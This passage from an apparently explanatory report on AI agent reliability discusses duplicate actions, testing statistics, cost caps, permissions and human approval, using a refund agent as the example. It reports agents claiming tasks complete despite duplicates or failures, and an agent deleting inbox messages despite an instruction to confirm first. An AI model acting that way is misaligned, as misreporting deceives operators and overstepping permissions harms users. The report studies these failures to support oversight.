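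Suppose an agent requests a refund for a customer and the payment service doesn't reply in time. The request may never have arrived, the reply may have been lost after the service paid the customer, or the service may still be processing the request. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. If it gives up, the customer may get nothing, and if it tries again, the customer may get two refunds.

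Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied this problem in 25,930 runs with nine recent models. The agents used simulated services for billing, email and other work, which failed in controlled ways. The strongest models duplicated an action at very different rates depending on what had gone wrong:

| What happened | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service completed the action, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
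| The service was still processing the request | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

In the first case, the strongest models checked whether the action had happened before they tried again. Weaker models repeated the action in 18% of runs. In the second case, the same check fails. An agent that looks for the refund after 30 seconds finds nothing and requests another, and then the first refund goes through after 90 seconds.

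Li proved that without a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress, no amount of checking can guarantee that a task is done exactly once. An agent that always completes the task within ten minutes when a request gets lost must send a second request within that time. If the first request is slow and takes effect after 20 minutes, the agent has the same information during the first ten, so it also sends a second request, and the task is done twice.

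Waiting longer helps only if the delays are short. In one of Li's tests, the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 13% of such delays last more than an hour.

#### Idempotency keys

The usual solution is an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original result and doesn't repeat the action. The agent can then safely retry in all three cases.

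When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, the agents used keys in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In every run that still had a duplicate, the agent had left the key off its first request or changed it when it retried. With a harness that attached the keys itself, agents completed 99% of tasks without a duplicate. A harness that automatically retried failed requests without telling the agent reduced the share of tasks completed without a duplicate from 72% to 50%.

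The key has to stay the same for every attempt at the same action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the current time period. If the agent rewords a note to the customer or retries in the next period, the key could change, and the service would then pay again. If the shop allows only one refund per claim, the claim number would make a better key.

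Some actions are safe to repeat without a key. In Li's simulated billing service, refunding the same charge a second time has no effect. Repeating a refund is more dangerous if a shop's refund tool sends a new bank transfer or gift card each time.

#### Partial completion and changed interfaces

A request can also stop halfway. If the agent asks for ten refunds at once and the connection drops after five, the agent has to find out which customers have been paid and request only the remaining refunds. Li's proof that keys are sufficient assumes the service can resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.

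A tool's interface may also change, for example when a vendor renames a field. In Li's tests, the service rejected the old name with an error, which gave the agent a chance to correct the call. A service that ignores unknown fields would be worse, because if the renamed field were a filter, the agent would get unfiltered results, as in the search by company size.

#### Compensating actions

A compensating action reverses the effect of an earlier one, for example by cancelling a duplicate refund before the bank processes it. It is a weaker remedy than a key because it comes after the mistake has happened. Li counts a double charge as a failure even if the agent later returns the money. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

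In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A shop therefore can't rely on the agent's report to catch duplicates and should compare its payment records with its approved claims.

### What tools add to the bill

Every call to the model includes the descriptions of all available tools. If the refund agent has 50 tools with descriptions of 200 tokens each, the descriptions add 10,000 tokens to each prompt, or 200,000 over a 20-step run. With caching, the cost of a refund rises from $0.39 to about $0.54, even if the agent uses only four of the tools.

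Removing unneeded tools before the run saves most of this money and prevents the agent from misusing them. Removing them during the run would invalidate the cache, as would changing a strict output format. Anthropic also adds a short explanation of that format to the prompt, which uses a few more tokens.

Xu lists retries among the hidden costs of agents. If a failed call adds two steps to a 20-step refund, the cost with caching rises 16%, from $0.39 to $0.45. A long result, such as the 10,000-token order history in the earlier example, also makes every later call more expensive.

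### What tool-use benchmarks count as success

Scores on tool-use benchmarks are hard to compare because each benchmark checks a different part of the process. BFCL mainly checks the structure of a call without running the function. τ-bench checks the final state of a database. ToolFailBench checks whether the answer uses the value that the tool returned. An agent could pass a structural check with a search that a real service would process incorrectly without returning an error.

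Simulated tools can hide such failures. Li, Guo and colleagues argue that simulators behave as the documentation describes, so they don't reproduce undocumented faults such as a service ignoring a filter. They also found that earlier benchmarks scored whether the agent reached the right answer, but not whether the service had returned what the agent requested.

Duplicates can go unnoticed for a similar reason. A benchmark that checks only whether the customer received a refund would pass an agent that issued it twice. Li's benchmark records every completed action and counts any excess as a failure. It connects to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools, so Li could run the same tests in three commercial harnesses and one minimal one. With the same model, all four produced almost the same results.

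The software that runs a model can also affect whether its tool calls work. Soni tested 22 models but left three out of the main results. Two wrote text that resembled tool calls but that the harness could not run, and the third produced unusable output because of a fault in the software that converts tokens to text. Ray found that one small model, SmolLM2, performed differently with constrained decoding in vLLM than in SGLang. A team that moves the same model to a different provider should therefore test its tool calls again.

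## How much testing it takes to show that an agent is reliable

Two refund agents can have the same average success rate and still differ in usefulness. Suppose a shop tests both on ten kinds of refund. The first agent succeeds 80% of the time on every kind. The second always succeeds on eight kinds and never on the other two. Both average 80%, but the chance of five successes in a row on a randomly chosen kind (pass^5) is 33% for the first agent and 80% for the second. The shop can send the two kinds that the second agent always fails on to a clerk, but the first agent could fail on any refund.

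An average can also hide an agent's tendency to make one kind of error. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 data-analysis tasks, most of them based on industrial quality control. At each stage, the agent had to check whether the data were sound enough for the next analysis. In matched tasks that differed only in their data, the models were right 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% when they should have stopped or changed course. In the full set of tasks, continuing was the right decision 248 times and stopping or changing course 52 times, so an agent that always continued would have been right 83% of the time.

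This scoring is strict because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where the agent should have stopped or changed course. When the researchers told the agents that stopping was acceptable, the highest-scoring agent's rate of correct decisions at such points rose from 23% to 79%, but its rate of correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%.

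### Estimating success over repeated runs

A tester has to estimate a task's true success rate p from c successes in n runs. The obvious estimate of pass^k, (c/n)^k, is too high on average. Suppose a task succeeds half the time, so its true pass^2 is 25%. A tester who runs it twice will see two successes a quarter of the time and estimate 100%, one success half the time and estimate 25%, and no successes a quarter of the time and estimate 0%. These estimates average 37.5%.

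The standard estimators avoid this bias by looking at every possible group of k runs among the n:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups in which every run succeeded

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups with at least one success

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent completes a refund in 8 of 10 runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%, while raising the 80% success rate to the fifth power gives 33%. A tester should calculate the estimate for each task and then average across tasks.

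How precise is that average? Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks with n runs each,

variance of the average = (variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p)/n) / M

More runs of the same tasks shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is. By the formula, even unlimited runs of 20 such tasks would leave an error of about 6.5 points. (More runs do help if the tester only wants to know how the agent performs on those 20 tasks.)

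Milletarì and Kundu also tested an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 507 business tasks before and after extra training. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of five business areas, but its measured success rate fell on 126 tasks. Some of those drops were due to chance. Pass@5 did not change significantly, so the training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

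### Twelve measures of reliability

Success rates leave out a lot of what an operator needs to know, such as whether costs are stable and how much damage failures do. In February 2026, researchers at Princeton University proposed a broader set of measures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which they later revised. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve measures:

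| Dimension | Measure | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether runs use similar amounts of money, time and calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool names change |
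| | Prompts | Accuracy when the instructions have different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident when it is right |
| | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Whether the agent follows its rules |
| | Harm severity | How much damage its failures do |

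The measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The main formulas are simple:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

resource consistency = exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation of each resource divided by its mean, averaged over the resources

calibration = 1 − the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping runs by confidence

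If wrong dates or failed searches reduce an agent's accuracy from 80% to 60%, its robustness is 0.75. If the standard deviation of its resource use is half the mean, its resource consistency is 0.61. An agent that is always 90% confident but right only 55% of the time has a calibration of 0.65.

A shop can't decide which refunds to review from good calibration alone. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for good and bad refunds. Discrimination measures how well confidence scores separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

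The February version's formula for outcome consistency didn't work. It divided the variance of a task's outcomes by p(1 − p), where p is the task's measured success rate. When outcomes are either success or failure, the variance is just a constant multiple of p(1 − p). With five runs, the formula therefore gives 1 if all the outcomes match and −0.25 for any mixture, whether the agent succeeded once or four times. The revised paper includes thanks to readers who spotted a mistake in the original calculation.

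#### What the researchers tested and found

The revised version covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models attempted 165 GAIA questions and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. The researchers dropped the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

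Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then tested the agents under worse conditions:

- They made tools fail with a probability of 20%.
- They changed the names and formats that the tools used.
- They had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users.

After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. A language model judged how serious any rule violations were.

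Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, even though accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier.

Consistency was the most persistent weakness. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, and their use of tokens and computing varied widely, especially on GAIA.

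Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more between runs. The measure may also explain part of the difference, because five failures out of five count as perfectly consistent. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

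Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, although the researchers tested only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, which is surprising because it seems less serious than a broken tool. This matters to a shop because customers word their requests differently.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A shop could therefore trust a recent agent's average confidence more than its ability to pick out the refunds it got wrong.

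Newer models also broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund, the error that matters most in the refund example.

#### Is reliability separate from capability?

Reliability needs its own tests because two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail very differently, like the two refund agents at the start of this section. One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. The researchers accept this for a perfect agent, which would always be consistent and could be fully confident every time, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that developers keep writing harder tests.

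Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several approaches may find a better one. The researchers agree and suggest that operators choose which measures to count. They also argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when nobody checks its work. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can be useful because a programmer reviews its suggestions, but the same rate could be unacceptable for an agent that issues refunds unsupervised.

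The study used two benchmarks and only one harness for each, so a different harness might change the results. The safety scores also depend on a language model's judgment. The agents ran at temperature zero, which may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise their accuracy. The choice of measures is partly subjective, so the separate results are more informative than the overall score.

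### Agents that operate a computer

Agents that use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing can solve many more tasks occasionally than they can solve every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested such agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so its result varied between runs on roughly four tasks in ten.

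To look for the causes, the researchers made three smaller open models deterministic, using temperature zero and batch-invariant kernels. This raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. Even with deterministic decoding, each model's pass^3 was well below its single-run success rate. If the kernels worked as intended, the remaining variation must have come from the computer, for example from differences in what was on the screen when the agent looked.

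Cosmetic changes to the screen also mattered for Claude Sonnet 4.6, lowering its pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 showed a smaller drop that could be due to chance, and Kimi K2.5, an open model, was unaffected.

Clearer instructions helped all three of these models:

| Model | pass^3 with original instructions | pass^3 with clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
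| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

The researchers wrote the clearer instructions with the help of the program that graded the tasks, so an ordinary user might not achieve as much. Still, clearer instructions add almost nothing to the cost of each run. They make an agent more certain to succeed without extra model calls or tighter restrictions, so they are another exception to the claimed trade-off.

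### Simple questions, asked many times

Long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong, but current models are also inconsistent on short ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same reasoning. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times, without letting them use tools.

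The main score is the probability that a model answers correctly 16 times in a row, four times for each of the four questions in a family. Its estimate is the product of the four questions' pass^4 estimates. With six tries per question, one wrong answer lowers that question's pass^4 estimate to C(5, 4)/C(6, 4), or 5/15. A single error in 24 tries therefore cuts the family's score from 100% to 33%.

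Here are the results for five of the models. The last column is a calculation of what the score would be if every try had the same chance of success:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | If every try had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
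| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

As on τ-bench, errors are concentrated in particular questions, so the real scores are much higher than those in the last column. On average, about half of the missing points came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes.

These results partly support the objection that capability brings reliability, since the models come out in almost the same order on both scores. But the single-try score makes them look much closer than they are. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points over 16 tries. (Refusals to answer account for 4.4 points of Opus's shortfall on the stricter score.)

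The scores would probably be higher on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. An agent that works only with text would also do better, because about 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading a picture. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, but the researchers didn't test them repeatedly.

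Kelly and colleagues also measured how much extra reasoning helps. GPT-6.2 Astra's score over 16 tries rose from 74.3% to 92.4% when its reasoning increased from an average of 14 tokens to 204. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 35.3% to 67.6%, but needed 6,340 tokens instead of 32. Gemini 4 Neon used over twelve times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest and didn't improve. Extra reasoning helped much more with text and calculation than with pictures. How many tokens it takes to make an agent more reliable therefore depends heavily on the model and the task, so an operator has to measure it.

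### The cost of proof

An operator who needs failures to be rare has to run many tests, even if the agent passes all of them. Suppose an agent fails with probability q on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − q)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A standard error would be misleading here because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, its usual estimate is zero when every run succeeds, although the true failure rate may not be zero.

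At $0.39 for each 20-step refund, the costs are:

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, with no failures | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $117 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $1,170 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $11,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $117,000 |

Each tenfold improvement in certainty costs ten times as much. Aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing that an agent gets fewer than one refund in a billion wrong would take three billion test runs and cost $1.17 billion.

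Someone or something also has to check each result. A program can compare the final state of a test database with the correct one at almost no cost. If a clerk has to review the runs at $1 each, checking 3,000 runs costs $3,000, more than the runs themselves cost.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 is twice as reliable as a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a failure. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A tester can allow for one failure by planning a longer test. With one failure in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 runs and $1,850.

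The refund agent falls far short of these limits. With a step error rate of 1%, it fails in 18% of its 20-step runs, and a few dozen tests would show that it isn't ready. To keep failures below 1 in 1,000 over 20 steps, it would need a step error rate of about 1 in 20,000.

How much testing is worth paying for depends on what a failure costs. If a typical mistake loses the shop $25, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 costs at most 2.5 cents per refund, so a small shop has little reason to spend $117,000 to show that the rate is even lower. An agent that could delete the shop's whole customer database would need much stronger evidence, or a harness that makes the deletion impossible.

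#### What a broad evaluation costs

Measuring all twelve aspects of reliability costs several times as much as getting a single benchmark score. The Princeton protocol calls for five ordinary runs of each task, five reworded versions, at least one run with failing tools, and at least one with changed formats. That is at least 12 attempts at every task, assuming one run per reworded version.

One pass through GAIA on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $666 with Claude Opus 4 and $122 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so twelve passes would cost about $8,000 and $1,500. Newer models may be cheaper for the same work, but twelve passes would still cost twelve times as much as one.

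This is affordable for a company that runs an agent at scale. It is harder to afford for academic researchers who want to compare 15 models, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* acknowledges free computing credits from OpenAI and Google. Such an evaluation also provides little information about rare failures. The paper's five runs of each of 165 questions make 825 runs, so even if an agent had never failed, the results would have shown only that its failure rate on similar questions was below about 0.4%. Even that bound is too optimistic, because the runs cover only 165 different questions.

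### Why results expire

A test result applies to the combination of model, prompt, harness and tools that was tested. Changing any of them can change the failure rate, as the experiments with reworded instructions and altered screens show. The Princeton researchers recommend that organisations assess how even a minor prompt change affects reliability before they deploy it.

A bigger or more expensive model does not always perform better. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% over 16 tries, compared with 85.8% for the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon. A provider can also replace a model. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash while the researchers were preparing their study and redirected requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A shop that had spent $1,170 testing the old model would have had no direct evidence about the new one. Repeating the test every month would cost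 about $14,000 a year.

A cheaper option is to compare the old and new versions on the same tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do this with McNemar's test, a standard statistical method that looks only at the tasks that changed. If g tasks go from unreliable to reliable and l tasks go the other way, the test calculates

(g − l)² / (g + l)

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the change had no overall effect. Suppose the shop rewrites its prompt and runs 200 test refunds three times each, which costs $234. If 12 tasks become reliable and 26 stop being reliable, the value is 5.2, and the shop should probably go back to the old prompt. If the numbers are 16 and 22, the value is 0.9, which could easily arise by chance.

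This method can detect a change that affects many requests, but not a rare failure that has become more common. If the failure rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a test of 600 runs will most likely produce no more than one failure at either rate.

### Test tasks and real requests

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the requests the agent will receive. Running the same tasks repeatedly doesn't meet that assumption. If the shop runs 100 different refunds 30 times each without a failure, it has 3,000 successful runs. But suppose the agent always misreads one clause of the returns policy, and that clause applies to 1 refund in 500. There is an 82% chance that none of the 100 test refunds involves it. For mistakes that repeat in this way, the test has only 100 independent cases, so the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

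The mix of requests in the test also matters. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of simple refunds and 10% of disputed ones. If 1% of the test refunds are disputed, the measured failure rate is about 0.2%. If 10% of real refunds are disputed, the real rate is about 1.1%, more than five times as high. Adding more runs with the same mix would make the 0.2% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real rate.

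Simulated customers can make tests too easy because they tend to be polite and clear. In *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), researchers at PayPal varied the customers' personalities. On one customer-support task, the agent always succeeded with some personalities but only half the time with another. The experiment had only 19 simulated conversations across five tasks, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, but the result shows how a test with one kind of customer could miss a problem.

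In traditional engineering, reliability means the probability of working without failure for a given time under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* explains why this definition is difficult to apply to agents. The definition requires clear criteria for failure, a known distribution of requests and a fixed set of operating conditions. A general-purpose agent may encounter any web page, tool or instruction, and its surroundings keep changing.

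A refund agent is closer to the traditional case because its job is narrow. The shop can draw test requests at random from its records, including the rude, vague and disputed ones, and compare the agent's decisions with the correct outcomes. The shop would still have to update the tests whenever its returns policy changed, and past requests can't show how customers will behave once they know they are dealing with an agent.

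## Limiting what an agent may do and spend

The refund agent chooses every step of a run, although most of its refunds follow the same few steps. A shop can take some of those choices away from the model and give them to ordinary software. These designs are in order of how much the model still decides:

| Design | What the model decides during a run | What happens in a case nobody planned for |
|---|---|---|
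| Free loop | Every step, and when to stop | The model improvises |
| Loop with permissions and approvals | Every step, but a rule or a person can block it | The model improvises within the rules |
| Fixed workflow | The content of some steps, but not their order | The run stops or goes to a person |
| Program that a model wrote earlier | Nothing, or the answers to a few narrow questions | The program fails or treats the case as a normal one |
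| Replay of a recorded run | Nothing | The replay fails or repeats the wrong actions |

### Capping a run

Even an agent that is free to choose its own steps needs a limit on each run. The harness can count steps, tokens, dollars or minutes and end the run when the count reaches a maximum. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) stopped coding agents after 250 steps and counted the stopped runs as failures. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) allowed one of its agents 120 commands, $5 and 40 minutes per turn, and graded whatever work the agent had done by the time it was stopped.

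A cap limits what a run can cost, but the shop still pays for the runs that the cap cuts off. Suppose, as before, that half of all refunds take 10 steps and half take 30, costing $0.145 and $0.735 with caching. A cap of 20 steps lowers the average cost of a run from $0.44 to $0.27. But the long runs now stop unfinished after costing $0.39 each, and a clerk has to handle those refunds from the beginning. When the cost of the unfinished runs is included, each refund the agent completes costs $0.54 instead of $0.44.

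Whether to continue depends on the chance of success and the cost still to come, not on what the shop has already spent. After 20 steps, the next ten cost about 35 cents. If completing the refund saves $1 of a clerk's time, the agent should continue when its chance of success is above 35%.

### Stopping runs that will probably fail

A long run is only weak evidence of failure. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs of two coding agents had 13% to 83% more steps than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. But hard tasks tend to cause both long runs and failures. When *Multi-step SWE* (2026) compared sessions of the same model on the same task, failed sessions lasted about as long as successful ones. Few failures came from running out of time. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete without mentioning any problem, which a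 cap does not prevent.

Some agents keep going when they should give up. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents in four environments and found that they were too optimistic about tasks they were unlikely to finish. Stopping early saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs.

A stopping rule will also end some runs that would have succeeded. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), the operator sets the maximum share of successful runs that may be stopped. Within that limit, a small monitoring model uses the task and the latest steps to identify as many failing runs as it can. *StopLoss* (2026) reports wrongly stopped runs alongside its savings for the same reason.

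Suppose a monitor checks the refund agent after ten steps, catches half of the failing runs and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones. If the agent fails 18% of the time, the monitor would stop 90 bad runs and 41 good ones in every 1,000. This would save about $32 in model use, but having a clerk spend two minutes on each of the 41 good refunds would cost $41. The monitor would therefore be worth having mainly because it prevents wrong refunds.

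### Telling the agent how much is left

Agents often don't track how much of their budget remains. In the study with the 120-command cap, agents tended to use all their commands exploring and submit nothing. This changed when the researchers showed them a running count.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested such a count with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. The last column divides the cost per question by the share of correct answers:

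| Cap on each tool | Agent sees its remaining budget | Correct answers | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | No | 10.3% | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| 30 calls | No | 10.5% | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| 100 calls | No | 12.6% | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| 10 calls | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

The paper reports a cost saving of 31.3% by comparing the last row with the third. With the same cap of 10 calls, the agent that could see its budget spent 31% more than the one that couldn't, and answered more questions correctly. Showing the budget therefore helped the agent use a small budget well but didn't reduce its spending. The model is from 2025, and newer ones may manage a budget differently.

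A harness can also score each possible next action and choose the best, with stopping as one of the options. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, used this formula:

score = expected gain − λ₁ × cost − λ₂ × uncertainty − λ₃ × redundancy

The model estimates the gain and uncertainty, and the operator sets the weights λ. On 200 HotpotQA questions, penalising searches that reworded an earlier one cut token use by 10.6%, from 1,294 to 1,157 per question, without making the answers worse.

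That saving is relative to an earlier version of the same controller. A free loop with no controller used 547 tokens and had a higher F1 score, 0.27 compared with 0.24 for the controller. F1 measures from 0 to 1 how well the words of an answer match the reference. The controller lets an operator see why the agent continued or stopped, but in this test it more than doubled token use.

### Permissions

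A spending cap won't stop an agent from deleting a customer's record in its first step, and written instructions may not either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway.

Software outside the model can enforce such a rule. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which the harness first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a safe list, and asks a person about the rest. The shop might forbid refunds above $100, allow all lookups, and ask a clerk about refunds between $50 and $100. *Predictable task execution*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends giving each agent only the access its job requires and warns that sending every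 action to a reviewer creates a bottleneck.

Coding agents apply limits at different points, according to a comparison of their documentation by Mandl and colleagues in October 2026. Claude Code checks individual actions and has an optional sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an action can reach. Codex also has a sandbox, and a separate policy determines which actions need approval. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate copy of the code and can't approve its own changes, so the main check comes after the work is done.

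### How carefully people review

Human approval catches some bad actions, but far from all of them. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants used one of three permission systems:

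| Permission system | Approval prompts | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| A model decides which actions need approval | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

In the second group, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, so a person had approved every one that went ahead. In the third group, people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the first group. Setting rules may have made them feel already protected, though the study can't show this.

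Some of these approvals were probably sensible. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that action, the group approved 32% of the unrequested actions. No real money or data was at risk. The groups also weren't fully random, because Yan assigned some later participants only to the third group.

Professional developers aren't necessarily more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code, 61% said this. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). This may be because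 they used agents more, although the difference remained after adjusting for frequency of use. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers.

Repetition also makes people less careful. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the prompts are probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

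A test with known dangerous commands is more informative. A blog post by Hyrax describes one that Anthropic ran, in which people caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%) and an automatic classifier caught 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it was replacing most prompts with the classifier. The catch rate is also hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked every command would catch 100%.

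#### What approval costs

In Yan's study, people who approved every action took about eight seconds per decision, which costs 6.6 cents for a clerk paid $30 an hour. Approving all 20 steps of a refund would cost $1.32, more than three times the $0.39 for the model. Approving only the final payment would add 6.6 cents. As a rough illustration, if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reviewers catch 13.6% of those, each one caught costs about $480 in reviewing time.

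Supervising agents takes effort as well as time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least half of the listed supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

Better approval prompts might help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in current products show only a raw command. A clerk who sees "Refund $60 for a complaint about one $25 bottle?" is much more likely to catch the mistake than one who sees a function name and two numbers.

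### Checking the result instead of every step

The shop needs fewer approvals if it checks only the result. Mandl and colleagues base a control model on this idea. The agent can vary its steps freely inside a bounded region, but nothing it produces there is official. At the end, a fixed exit check decides whether the result y becomes the new official state:

accept y if π(y) meets the conditions C

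As before, π(y) stands for the properties of a result y that later steps use, such as a refund's amount and account. Two results are equivalent if these properties match. People choose π and C before the run, and the agent can't change them.

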